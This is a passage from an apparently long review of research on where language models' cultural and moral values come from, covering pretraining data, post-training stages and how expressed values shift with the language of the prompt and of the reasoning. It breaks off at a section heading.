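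For English responses, 96.4% of the matched documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. These shares don't measure how much each stage influenced the responses, because the pretraining corpus is far larger and so offers more chances for a match. Post-training can also change which views a model expresses without supplying the exact words it uses.

Most matched documents were in the same language as the response: 97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. Farid and colleagues take this as evidence that the model draws on different text in different languages but reasons in similar ways. Utilitarian arguments, which judge actions by their consequences, dominated in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty were more common.

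However, a search for identical wording can find little except text in the same language, so OLMoTrace would miss an English essay that influenced an answer in Russian. The analysis of moral arguments also used a different model, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B, so the two findings don't describe the same system. Farid and colleagues caution that a match does not show that a document caused a judgment.

### When ambiguity looks like Western bias

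Some apparent leanings may have nothing to do with the views in the text. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, compiled 58,086 names of people, places, dishes and similar things from Arab and Western culture, in both Arabic and English. They inserted these names into sentences and asked models to pick them out. For places, Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly this often:

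| Language of the test | Arab places | Western places |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 80.7% | 95.6% |
| English | 98.6% | 99.9% |

The model had some knowledge of the Arab places, because it recognised nearly all of them in English. In Arabic, its accuracy fell for the rarest names, as expected, but also for Arab names that occurred more than a million times in a large web corpus. Many of these names are also ordinary Arabic words. For example, *makloube*, the name of a popular dish, also means "flipped". Western names mostly avoid this ambiguity because Arabic writers borrow them by sound, so *lasagna* in Arabic letters refers only to the dish.

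Other languages that use the Arabic script add to the confusion. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane is spelled the same as the Persian word for "weight", so a model trained on Arabic and Persian has to distinguish the two meanings.

*Tokenization*, the step that splits text into tokens, makes the problem worse. The usual methods merge letters that often occur together, so a very common word becomes a single token. The model then starts from the same token whether the word is a town's name or an adjective. Models did worst on single-token names, especially ambiguous ones, and the models with the largest Arabic vocabularies (the sets of tokens a model can use) did badly on such names. The effect was clearest in ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic, so Western text cannot have been the main cause there.

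Naous and Xu studied whether models recognise and choose names, which is only loosely related to values, but their findings make it harder to infer a biased corpus from a biased result. A developer who saw a model favour Western names over Arab ones in Arabic might add more Arabic text to the training data. This could help with rare names, but it would not resolve the ambiguous ones, and a larger Arabic vocabulary might make those harder. Words for values can be ambiguous too, so some of what looks like a model's weak grasp of a community's values may be confusion about which sense of a word its members are using.

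### Do models think in English?

A multilingual model passes text in every language through the same stack of *layers*. Each layer transforms a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. A final step converts the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. If French *fleur* and English "flower" produce similar hidden states in the middle layers, the model can use what it learned about flowers from English text when it writes in French. The same sharing could cause errors with *svoboda* and "freedom", whose meanings only partly overlap.

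Researchers examine the middle layers with the *logit lens*, a method that applies the model's final step to the output of earlier layers. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) used it on Meta's Llama 2 models. When a model had to translate *fleur* into Chinese, the last layer gave the correct character, but layers before it gave the English word "flower". *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) applied the lens to text in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) summarises this work as showing that hidden states are closer to English even when the input is in another language. *LinguaMap* (2026) reviews these and similar studies and describes an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon.

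The phrase suggests that a model translates a question into English, works out an answer and translates it back. *Do Llamas Work in English?* more cautiously proposes that the middle layers may represent concepts that belong to no particular language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. That would be unsurprising in Llama 2, whose training text was mostly English.

The logit lens is also limited because it expresses every hidden state as a token from the model's vocabulary, so even a concept that belonged to no language would appear as a word in one. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared it with two other methods on the same hidden states, in a task involving Turkish and French. One of those methods compares the positions of hidden states without converting them into words. The three methods gave three different estimates of which languages the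 model was using internally, so claims about which language a model uses internally depend partly on the method.

Performance tests suggest that models do not simply convert everything into English and work from there. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. If the models did all their work in English, the English version should have been at least as easy, unless the translation lost something. The study also controlled which language the models did their thinking in, and accuracy fell when both the question and the thinking were in English. The questions were factual, however, and language may affect moral judgments differently.

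Studies also disagree about which layers hold language-specific information. Earlier work placed it mostly in the first and last layers, with a more neutral region between them. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) tested this with strings that could be either Spanish or Portuguese, and reports that language-specific features are represented everywhere.

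The Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues offers behavioural evidence, which doesn't depend on interpreting hidden states. Training on Chinese state news changed the model's answers about China most in simplified Chinese, the script of the articles. The effect spread most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, then to Korean, and less to Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. English answers also became somewhat more favourable. This pattern suggests that the model's attitudes are partly shared across languages, since fully shared attitudes should have changed equally in every language and fully separate ones only in Chinese.

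The order matches the number of tokens each writing system shares with simplified Chinese, which suggests that attitudes spread through shared written forms as well as shared concepts. A model's answers about China in Japanese can therefore reflect attitudes from simplified Chinese text.

A model with English-centred hidden states would not necessarily take on the values of English speakers. It could represent *xiao* close to the English phrase "filial piety" and still learn from Chinese text how strongly people feel about it. This is plausible for Chinese because there is enough text to learn from. When a language has very little text, the model sees few examples of how that language's speakers differ from English speakers, so it is more likely to carry over what English writers tend to say.

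## What instruction and preference training do to inherited values

Nearly everyone who uses a language model uses a post-trained one. Comparing such an assistant with its base model can help show whether a Western lean came from the corpus or from the developer's later choices. The lean may come from both, if post-training strengthens a weak lean already in the base model.

Outsiders can make this comparison only with open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to release the base versions of their current models. Researchers also have to reword the questions as text for a base model to continue, and the rewording may change the answers.

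### Example answers

In *supervised fine-tuning*, usually the first step of post-training, the model learns to predict example answers much as it learned to predict web pages. People write some of these examples. Others are users' conversations with ChatGPT, or text that a developer generated with an existing model. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports which languages two collections of these examples contained. UltraChat had 1,458,969 examples in English, four in Korean and three in Indonesian. The examples for Tülu 2, which its developers meant to be an English assistant, were 13% non-English, mostly because they included ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

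English examples can change a model's behaviour in other languages, because all its languages share the same parameters. Ryan and colleagues found that post-training improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages they tested. But when the task was to find the answer to a question in a passage, the assistant trained on UltraChat got worse in six of the nine languages. All four assistants got worse in Bengali, which had only 71 examples in Tülu's collection and none in UltraChat.

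Values are harder to trace from one language to another. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, further trained Google's mT5 models on sentences from the Bible, the Quran or Wikipedia, in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. They tested the models on 237 statements based on the WVS in 13 languages. In the smallest model, 2,000 sentences of scripture changed between 9% and 43% of the answers, depending on the languages and the text. But on average only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language. The sentences that most influenced a given change were rarely translations of each other, so Choenni and colleagues suspected that the content was not the main cause.

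The training in this study continued the pretraining task and used no example answers, and mT5 matched human surveys poorly both before and after it. The study is still a useful warning that a model's answers can change after further training without the model absorbing the values of the new text.

Later work with real example answers found a clearer effect of content. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) prepared 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, based on prompts written by people from 75 countries. They trained small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat, a collection of real users' English conversations with an OpenAI model, or Alpaca, a collection of English tasks and answers generated by a model. GPT-4o then classified each trained model's answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

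On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points, and the share peaked within roughly the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. Both effects matched the training examples. On the topics tested, 72% of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither collection's creators had set out to teach views on immigration. WildChat's neutrality probably came from OpenAI's post-training, so one company's choices can pass into models that other developers build.

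### Preference ratings

Training on preference ratings usually comes after training on example answers. Of the four assistants that Ryan and colleagues studied, only Meta's Llama 2 Chat was trained on human ratings. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for the other three. Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI's raters for an early assistant were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia.

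A common method turns the ratings into a numerical reward for each answer. It then trains the model to earn high rewards without moving far from its starting point. For two possible answers, A and B, the ideal result is:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((reward for A − reward for B) ÷ β)

The developer picks β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Suppose a model chooses freedom over security 66% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, and β is 0.5. If answers that choose freedom score one point higher than answers that choose security, the share choosing freedom rises to 93%. If they score one point lower, it falls to 21%. If both score the same, it stays at 66%.

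Preference ratings may usually reward different values equally. Bhatia and colleagues examined two popular sets of English ratings and found that the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in length, tone and style. Training on these ratings generally changed the models' stances little. One exception was climate change, where one method raised the share of supportive answers by 27 points, a larger increase than Alpaca's examples produced on immigration.

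The researchers also created 9,453 pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides, and with these the result depended on the training method. Proximal policy optimisation, which follows the scheme above, left stances on immigration almost unchanged, whichever side was rated higher. The formula describes an end point that a real training run may not reach. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward, strongly reinforced a stance the model already tended to take, but training for the opposite stance moved the model only partway toward it.

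A biased reward doesn't always produce a biased assistant. Ryan and colleagues tested the program that scored answers during the training of an assistant called Starling. The program gave higher scores to answers to "Where are you from?" that named an English-speaking Western country than to those that named a country in the Middle East or Africa. On 554 opinionated Reddit questions about countries, it rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States. Yet Starling did not seem to pick up this bias.

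### Written principles

In *constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, a model uses a list of written principles to judge and revise its answers. The authors are easier to identify than for the other two methods. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, the 2023 principles for Anthropic's Claude models drew on sources such as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is 79 pages of English. It credits named staff, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and states that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

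A model can apply a principle written in English to its answers in any language, including Hindi. But it still has to interpret the principle, and it may do so using what it learned in pretraining. "Respect the user's autonomy", for example, could mean helping a daughter choose for herself or helping her follow a family decision she has accepted.

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 55 WVS questions on which countries differ widely. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77. Without the instruction to answer as if taking a survey, Claude refused more often, but the values in its remaining answers did not change, so they probably come from training.

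On most questions, Claude's answer was more extreme than any country's average, partly because averaging different people's answers pulls a country's score away from the ends of the scale. A respondent who always picks 10 on a ten-point scale will exceed every national average, because some people in every country pick a lower number. In Pourdavood's test, Claude usually gave the same answer in all five runs.

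Pourdavood suggests that a constitution may codify the cultural leaning of the training data when the people who write it belong to the culture that dominates that data. The study cannot test this because it had no base model for comparison. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from May 2025, so the results reflect Anthropic's earlier principles and not the 2026 constitution.

### Base models compared with their assistants

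Ryan and colleagues were among the first to compare models' opinions across the stages of training. They used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how closely each model's probabilities matched each country's answers. In every assistant they tested, post-training increased agreement with the United States relative to China, Jordan and Nigeria. Agreement with the United States changed little relative to Germany, Australia and Brazil, so the models moved toward a group of countries rather than toward the United States alone. These figures measure only the change during post-training, so a base model could already have leaned the same way.

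Political tests show a similar pattern. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by David Rozado in which most chat models leaned left while their base versions were comparatively neutral. But a neutral score is ambiguous, because a base model that picks options almost at random will also score near the centre.

Averages can also hide changes in how much answers vary. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) followed Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from the base model through the stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented post-training programme. Each version received short descriptions of real WVS respondents in 12 countries and predicted their answers to six questions. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers, so 1 is ideal.

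| Stage | Correct answers | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 50.6% | 0.60 |

Training on example answers halved the spread of the models' answers and hardly improved accuracy, and the later stages did not restore the spread. The models also began to preserve the variety of opinion in Western countries better than elsewhere. Some of the base model's extra spread was error, since its wrong answers were further off on average. All four versions were less accurate than always choosing each question's most common answer, which would be right 52.6% of the time. Still, the base model's overall distribution of answers was closer to people's than any later version's.

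Models also become less varied when they choose which culture to talk about. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, wrote 1,320 open questions and translated them into 23 other languages. One asks the model to choose a place and briefly describe the values that shape family life there. Eight widely used assistants chose countries where the question's language is official between 43% (Command R) and 78% (GPT-4o mini) of the time. Among other countries, five models named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and one named the two equally often.

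To find out when this preference arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with their post-trained versions, in English only. They measured how evenly each model spread its choices, on a scale where 1 means it named all places equally often. The post-trained version scored lower in seven of the eight pairs. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the score fell from 0.79 to 0.65. Most of the post-trained models named more countries in total, but they chose Japan and the United States far more often.

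In the Allen Institute's OLMo models, which are also available in an intermediate version, the change came mainly from the example answers. In the largest model, evenness fell from 0.77 to 0.65 after supervised fine-tuning and then recovered to 0.71. The base models already named the United States often, so post-training intensified at least part of an existing pattern. The base models also received a reworded prompt, which may explain some of the difference.

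Pretraining may matter here too. Across the 24 languages, assistants named more countries in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl (a rank correlation of 0.84). Languages with a lot of web text probably also have more example answers, so this correlation doesn't show how much each training stage contributes. A model that favors Japan as an example also doesn't necessarily favor Japanese values, since it can describe a Japanese family and then judge it by American standards.

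### Moral concepts inside the model

If an assistant never mentions loyalty, post-training may have removed the concept or only made the model less likely to use it. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, also called purity) in the hidden states of seven base models and the post-trained version of each. For loyalty, they gave a model about 200 scenarios involving loyalty, averaged the resulting hidden states, and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. This produced a direction for loyalty, just as subtracting *poor* from *rich* gives a direction for wealth in word embeddings.

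They then checked whether each direction distinguished Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation from a baseline of ordinary social conventions. It did so for all five foundations in all seven base models, though sometimes only weakly. Every direction ranked a random pair of texts correctly at least 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Post-training made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral 7B, but it made all five moral foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 70B changed little. When Yu and colleagues added the direction for one foundation to a model's hidden states, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted toward that foundation. Post-training made this intervention less effective in the Qwen models and more effective in the Llama and Mistral models.

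The model therefore has these concepts before any developer writes an example answer, so post-training does not teach it morality from nothing. But having the concepts does not determine the model's priorities, because it can distinguish loyalty from care and still favour either one.

### Dividing responsibility between the stages

A Western lean cannot be divided into, say, 60% from pretraining and 40% from post-training, because the effects of the two stages do not simply add together. Suppose post-training makes a model choose its most likely answer nearly every time, as a low temperature does, without favouring any particular view. The corpus would then have determined the direction of the lean, and post-training its strength. This is a realistic possibility, given the narrowing that Ziaei and Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found.

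Within post-training, example answers seem to affect values most. They had the largest effect in three studies that used different models and measured different things. A 2026 post by Josh Engels and colleagues, which Bhatia and colleagues cite, reports a similar pattern for safety behaviour in Google's Gemini. Preference ratings can also change values, but the commonly used sets of ratings seem to contain little disagreement about values. The separate effect of written principles is still unknown.

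There is strong evidence that text can shape a model's values, since the experiment with Chinese state media showed that a few thousand documents can change a model's answers. The evidence that the Western lean comes from text is weaker. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found the lean in models by American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, who are unlikely to have all chosen Western values deliberately. They may share a source, such as English web text or example answers generated by the same few models. However, the paper attributes the lean mainly to the test, a set of ten questions in English.

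It also examined AceGPT-7B, a model post-trained in Arabic, which did not move toward Arab values. This would be evidence against both explanations, but the model's answers could not be placed reliably on the cultural map.

A better test would vary both stages of training. Researchers could take base models trained on different countries' text and train each one separately on several sets of example answers, which people in those countries had written independently for the same tasks. Existing studies each cover part of this design. Choenni and colleagues varied the language of the later training but used translations of the same texts, while Bhatia and colleagues varied the content but used only English.

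## How a model's values change with the language of the conversation

The values a trained model expresses can still vary with the prompt language, the cultural framing and the reasoning language. Suppose a student in Izmir asks a chatbot in Turkish whether she should turn down a job her father found for her, and mentions that she is Turkish. The model may reason in English before it answers in Turkish. The language of her question, her mention of being Turkish and the language the model reasons in could each change the advice.

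In everyday use, the language of a question, the user's likely culture and the language the model reasons in tend to change together. Most people who write in Turkish are Turkish, so the language is a strong clue to the user's culture, and models often reason in the language of the question. Researchers can measure the influence of one only if they hold the others constant.

### Prompt language and cultural framing in surveys

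*LLMs and Cultural Values* compared prompt language with cultural framing in ten models, using Hofstede's 24 questions and 39 from the WVS. It covered 11 languages, each paired with one country, and asked every question in four versions. For Turkey, these were:

- in Turkish, with no particular perspective
- in Turkish, from the perspective of a human
- in Turkish, from the perspective of a Turkish person
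- in English, from the perspective of a Turkish person

The researchers ran each version 12 times under slightly different settings, for a total of 332,640 responses. They excluded the version with no perspective from most of the analysis because models kept switching between answering as a person and as a machine. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure time very important and sometimes not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any. The Turkish question from a "human" perspective therefore shows the effect of language alone, and the English question from a "Turkish" perspective shows the effect of framing alone.

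Language and framing changed the answers by similar amounts. For each question, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the 11 countries' average answers by their mean. On the WVS questions, this ratio averaged 0.16 for language alone and 0.18 for framing alone, compared with 0.21 for real respondents. On Hofstede's questions, language changed the answers more than framing did (0.21 against 0.15).

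Framing was better, however, at making the answers differ in the way that people's answers do. The table shows how well the models' differences between countries correlated with those found in the human surveys:

| | Hofstede's dimensions | WVS questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language alone | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Language and framing | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Framing alone, in English | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Writing in Turkish changes a model's answers, but mostly not in the direction in which Turks differ from other people. Even when the prompt specified whose perspective to take, the models matched human differences less well in the local language than in English. Cao and colleagues found the opposite with an early version of ChatGPT. *LLMs and Cultural Values* suggests that models encode comparisons between cultures better in English. This is plausible because people who compare many nations often write in English,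 but much of that writing is by outsiders and full of clichés. When the researchers asked for a Dutch person's ideal job, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields. Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade". A model could match human differences well by repeating stereotypes that happen to rank countries correctly.

When the researchers compared full sets of answers to 23 WVS questions, using the local language did not weaken the match between the models and the intended country. With framing, the models' answers correlated with the country's at 0.57 in the local language and 0.55 in English. With the local language but no framing, the correlation was 0.47.

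With almost any prompt, though, the models' answers stayed closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. When the researchers asked in English for an Indian perspective, the answers correlated at 0.72 with those of Americans and at only 0.20 with those of Indians. Chinese and French models had the same tendency as American ones. The answers moved clearly away from those of the four countries only when the researchers asked for an Arab perspective, and they then matched the answers of Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) better than those of Egyptians (0.48).

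People in the four countries answer these questions similarly, so a model that leans toward one of them will be close to all four without leaning toward each separately. Correlations also don't measure how far apart the answers are. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), Indians rate homosexuality 2.7 on average, while the models averaged 8.2 when a prompt targeted India. On most of the ten ethical questions, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring countries was two to four times smaller in the models' answers than in people's.

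### The effect of reasoning language

In the paternity dispute, the story and the model's reasoning were in the same language, either English or Chinese. Li and colleagues also tested English stories with Chinese reasoning and Chinese stories with English reasoning. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. For each dilemma, a model had to decide whether the narrator was at fault.

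Let B(story, reasoning) be the percentage of dilemmas in which a model blames the narrator, given the language of the story and the language of the reasoning. Each effect is the average of two differences:

input effect = ½ × |B(Chinese, English) − B(English, English)| + ½ × |B(Chinese, Chinese) − B(English, Chinese)|

reasoning effect = ½ × |B(English, Chinese) − B(English, English)| + ½ × |B(Chinese, Chinese) − B(Chinese, English)|

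In an invented example, a model blames the narrator in 45% of English stories when it reasons in English and 37% when it reasons in Chinese. For Chinese stories, the figures are 42% and 35%. The input effect, which is the average difference between English and Chinese stories, is then 2.5 percentage points. The reasoning effect, which is the average difference between reasoning in English and in Chinese, is 7.5 points.

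Nine models completed all four combinations. On the Reddit dilemmas, the reasoning effect averaged 7.2 points and the input effect 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the averages were 6.9 and 3.3. Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. The paternity dispute fits this pattern, because the verdict depended on the language of the reasoning, whichever language the story was in.

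The twofold difference holds only for overall blame rates. Li and colleagues also counted how many individual verdicts changed. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the story's language flipped about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language flipped more verdicts in seven of the nine models.

Both results can be true because opposite changes cancel out in an overall rate. If a Chinese translation turns 10 of 100 verdicts from blame to innocence and another 10 from innocence to blame, 20 of the people who asked get a different answer, but the blame rate stays the same. Apparently, changing the language the model reasoned in shifted verdicts mostly in one direction, while changing the story's language shifted them in both.

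The experiment did not fully isolate the effect of reasoning language. The instruction to reason in Chinese, for example, told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which is also cultural framing. When the researchers asked models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effects shrank but did not disappear. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts, so some of the leniency may come from less deliberation.

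Some models also ignored instructions to reason in English about Chinese stories, with compliance ranging from 0% to 97%. Models nearly always complied when told to reason in Chinese about English stories. Among the models that mostly complied, the language of the reasoning affected verdicts on the Chinese dilemmas 1.6 times as much as the language of the input. The experiment also controlled only the written reasoning, which may not match the computation that produces the verdict.

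To test whether the models' priorities had changed, Li and colleagues estimated how strongly each moral concern, such as care or loyalty, predicted blame. The order of the concerns stayed much the same across the four combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The models' overall tendency to blame anyone changed more. A model could still appeal to a different value when explaining a single verdict, as in the paternity dispute.

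### Ordinary conversations in twenty languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined actual use rather than answers to questionnaires. It analysed 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which the user had asked for something subjective. The sample covered three Claude models and the site's 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

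Claude itself read the conversations and marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement, accuracy or brevity, each answer expressed. A statistical procedure then identified values that tended to occur together and arranged them along four axes. For example, answers that Claude marked as warm were often also encouraging and positive, but less often rigorous, so one axis runs from warmth to rigour.

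| Axis | Languages toward the first end | Languages toward the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth to rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth to brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour to execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Execution here means producing a polished, confident result, and candour means being open about uncertainty and mistakes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and praised people's ideas more often. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for an opinion on identical business plans, one in Hindi and the other in Russian. Claude's answers may lead them to judge the plan differently.

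The four axes capture 15% of the variation in the values that Claude marked, and language accounts for only part of that 15%. For scale, among the three models, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations toward caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 toward deference. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 answer would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 answer about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. Users might notice a gap of that size over many conversations but not in one.

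People writing in Hindi may make different requests than people writing in Russian, so the researchers adjusted for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. But they could not assign languages at random, and Anthropic acknowledges that users' age, profession or region may also affect the answers. The study therefore measures the answers that speakers of each language receive, without separating the effects of the prompt's language, any framing in the user's messages, and the language the model reasons in.

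Anthropic doesn't yet know why the values Claude expresses vary by language. Claude has more training data in some languages than in others, so training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data. The data for some languages may also include more professional writing, which may express different values from casual writing. Or Claude may be following each language's conversational norms.

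### Neutral texts in sixteen languages

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) wrote all the prompts themselves, which avoided differences between users. They had 11 models write about 14 topics, from democracy to public transport, in 16 languages. Each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones on every topic in every language, about 74,000 passages in total.

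A program converted each passage into a list of numbers and learned to distinguish the model's own arguments for and against. It then placed the neutral passages on a scale between the two. Their average position is the *neutral point*. On immigration, for example, the models' neutral passages were closer to their arguments in favour when the prompt was in German than when it was in English.

Languages differed most on democracy. Relative to the average for that topic, neutral texts leaned toward the case for it in Arabic and the case against it in Japanese. Languages also differed on less obviously moral subjects, such as public transport, which all 11 models wrote about more favourably in Chinese than in Portuguese. No language leaned the same way on every topic.

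The pattern was largely similar across the models. When the researchers used the average of ten models to predict how the eleventh would vary across languages and topics, the predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.61, so a single developer's training choices are unlikely to explain the pattern. The models may share training text, but they also all received the same translated prompts, and an odd translation could have shifted all their answers in the same direction.

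Each scale comes from one model's writing in one language, so nobody has to decide what counts as neutral in Thai. But the method can miss a change that affects all of the model's writing equally. If a model's Thai texts about gender, including its arguments on both sides, were all more conservative than its English ones, the neutral point might not move.

### What a fivefold variance ratio means

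Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that prompt language explains about five times as much systematic variance in the neutral point as the choice of model. Variance measures how spread out scores are, and it can be divided among the things that cause the spread. The systematic part is what depends on the model, language and topic:

| Source | Share of systematic variance | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|
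| Language, including how its effect varies by topic | 62% | 7.4% |
| Topic | 26% | 3.1% |
| Model, including how its effect varies by language and topic | 12% | 1.4% |
| Differences among passages for the same model, language and topic | – | 88.0% |

The fivefold ratio is 7.4 for language divided by 1.4 for the choice of model. It is high partly because the choice of model mattered so little. If the variance between models had been half as large, the ratio would have been about ten, even if the effect of language had stayed the same.

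Most of the 88% comes from the wording of the prompts. The ten neutral passages in each group came from ten different prompts, such as requests for a news article "about" a topic or a report "concerning" it. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model's choice of words nearly fixed, hardly reduced this variation.

The researchers also estimated how far each kind of change typically moves the neutral point, in units of roughly one standard deviation across all passages. Changing the language moved it by 0.28, swapping "about" for a near-synonym such as "regarding" by 0.16, and changing the model by 0.09. The small wording change had more than half the effect of changing the language and nearly twice the effect of changing the model.

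The effect of language on a single text is small. It matters more across many texts, because random differences in wording tend to average out while a shift due to language doesn't. Based on the variances in the table, language would account for about 36% of the variation between averages of ten passages. A newspaper that generated hundreds of articles in Japanese could develop a consistent slant that no reader would notice in any single article.

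### Evidence of stability across languages

Some researchers have found that models express much the same values in every language. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) uses 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". The researchers asked two American and two Chinese models to argue both sides of each statement and then agree or disagree, once in English and once in Chinese. They converted the answers into scores from −2 to +2 on Hofstede's six dimensions.

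Most of the differences between the models' scores in English and Chinese were not statistically significant. The exceptions were mainly in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and not all of them matched differences between Americans and Chinese people. GPT-4.1's score for long-term orientation rose from 0.18 in English to 0.64 in Chinese, which fits Hofstede's scores for the two countries. But DeepSeek-R1's score for power distance fell from −0.22 in English to −0.43 in Chinese, although Chinese people score much higher on it than Americans.

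The two studies averaged their results differently, which may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Amayuelas and colleagues. In the study of neutral texts, differences between languages that held across topics accounted for only 1.0% of all variance, while differences that changed direction from topic to topic accounted for 6.4%. Negru and colleagues averaged answers about many topics into each score, so the topic-specific differences would largely cancel, as opposite flips did in the blame rates.

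Their test could also miss moderate differences because it used few statements, only 24 for long-term orientation and at most 116 for any dimension. So a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a model's values are the same in both languages. The researchers translated the statements with Google Translate, and no Chinese speaker checked the translations, so translation errors could have caused some of the differences.

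Negru and colleagues also report that American and Chinese models reflect the values of their home countries, whereas *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that models from both countries lean the same way. But Negru and colleagues based this comparison only on statements on which the American and Chinese groups of models disagreed, which exaggerates the gap. When they used all the relevant statements, DeepSeek-R1 looked more like the American models on several dimensions. They also questioned each group in its developers' language, so the comparison combines the effects of developer and prompt language.

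Moore, Deshpande and Yang, cited in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, also found that larger models answer fairly consistently across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics. A model can therefore be stable on most questions and still give different answers on the few that divide cultures.

### Survey answers, free text and advice

The studies use "values" to mean different things. The WVS measures what people think is right or important, while Anthropic's axes mostly describe how Claude treats the user and the task. Warmth is one of these axes, and a warm reply to the student in Izmir could either encourage her to follow her own plans or praise her for respecting her father's wishes. More warmth in Hindi therefore doesn't show that Claude is more collectivist in Hindi.

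To test whether their results matched human values, Amayuelas and colleagues compared the neutral points in 16 languages on 11 of their topics with WVS answers from countries where people speak those languages. They found no reliable correlation on any topic, though with only 16 languages the test could have missed a moderate relationship. Language also explained hardly more of the variance on topics they had classed in advance as value-laden (8.1%) than on technical ones (7.1%). Language evidently changes what models write, but there is little sign that the changes follow its speakers' values.

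To give advice, a model has to apply values to someone's situation. In a study reviewed in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Kharchenko and colleagues asked five models for advice in English and 35 other languages. The advice varied, but mostly not in ways that matched the values of each language's speakers. All five models consistently favoured long-term orientation, on which East Asian countries score high and the United States scores low. The researchers report only one significant match, for individualism in GPT-4o's advice in languages with plenty of training text.

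Individualism was also the dimension on which the survey answers in *LLMs and Cultural Values* matched people's answers best, with a correlation of 0.78 for English framing. The two methods agree somewhat about individualism but give little reason to think survey scores predict a model's advice on other matters. According to Negru and colleagues, Kharchenko and colleagues found that models can distinguish opposing values and still fail to apply them consistently. Researchers who want to know what advice models give have to test the advice itself, for example by giving a model the same personal problem from users in several countries.

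The political audits in Chinese and English also used open questions, and found that answers about China were more favourable in Chinese. They measured attitudes to a government, so they don't establish whether answers about family or religion change in the same way.

### Unstable answers to multiple-choice questions

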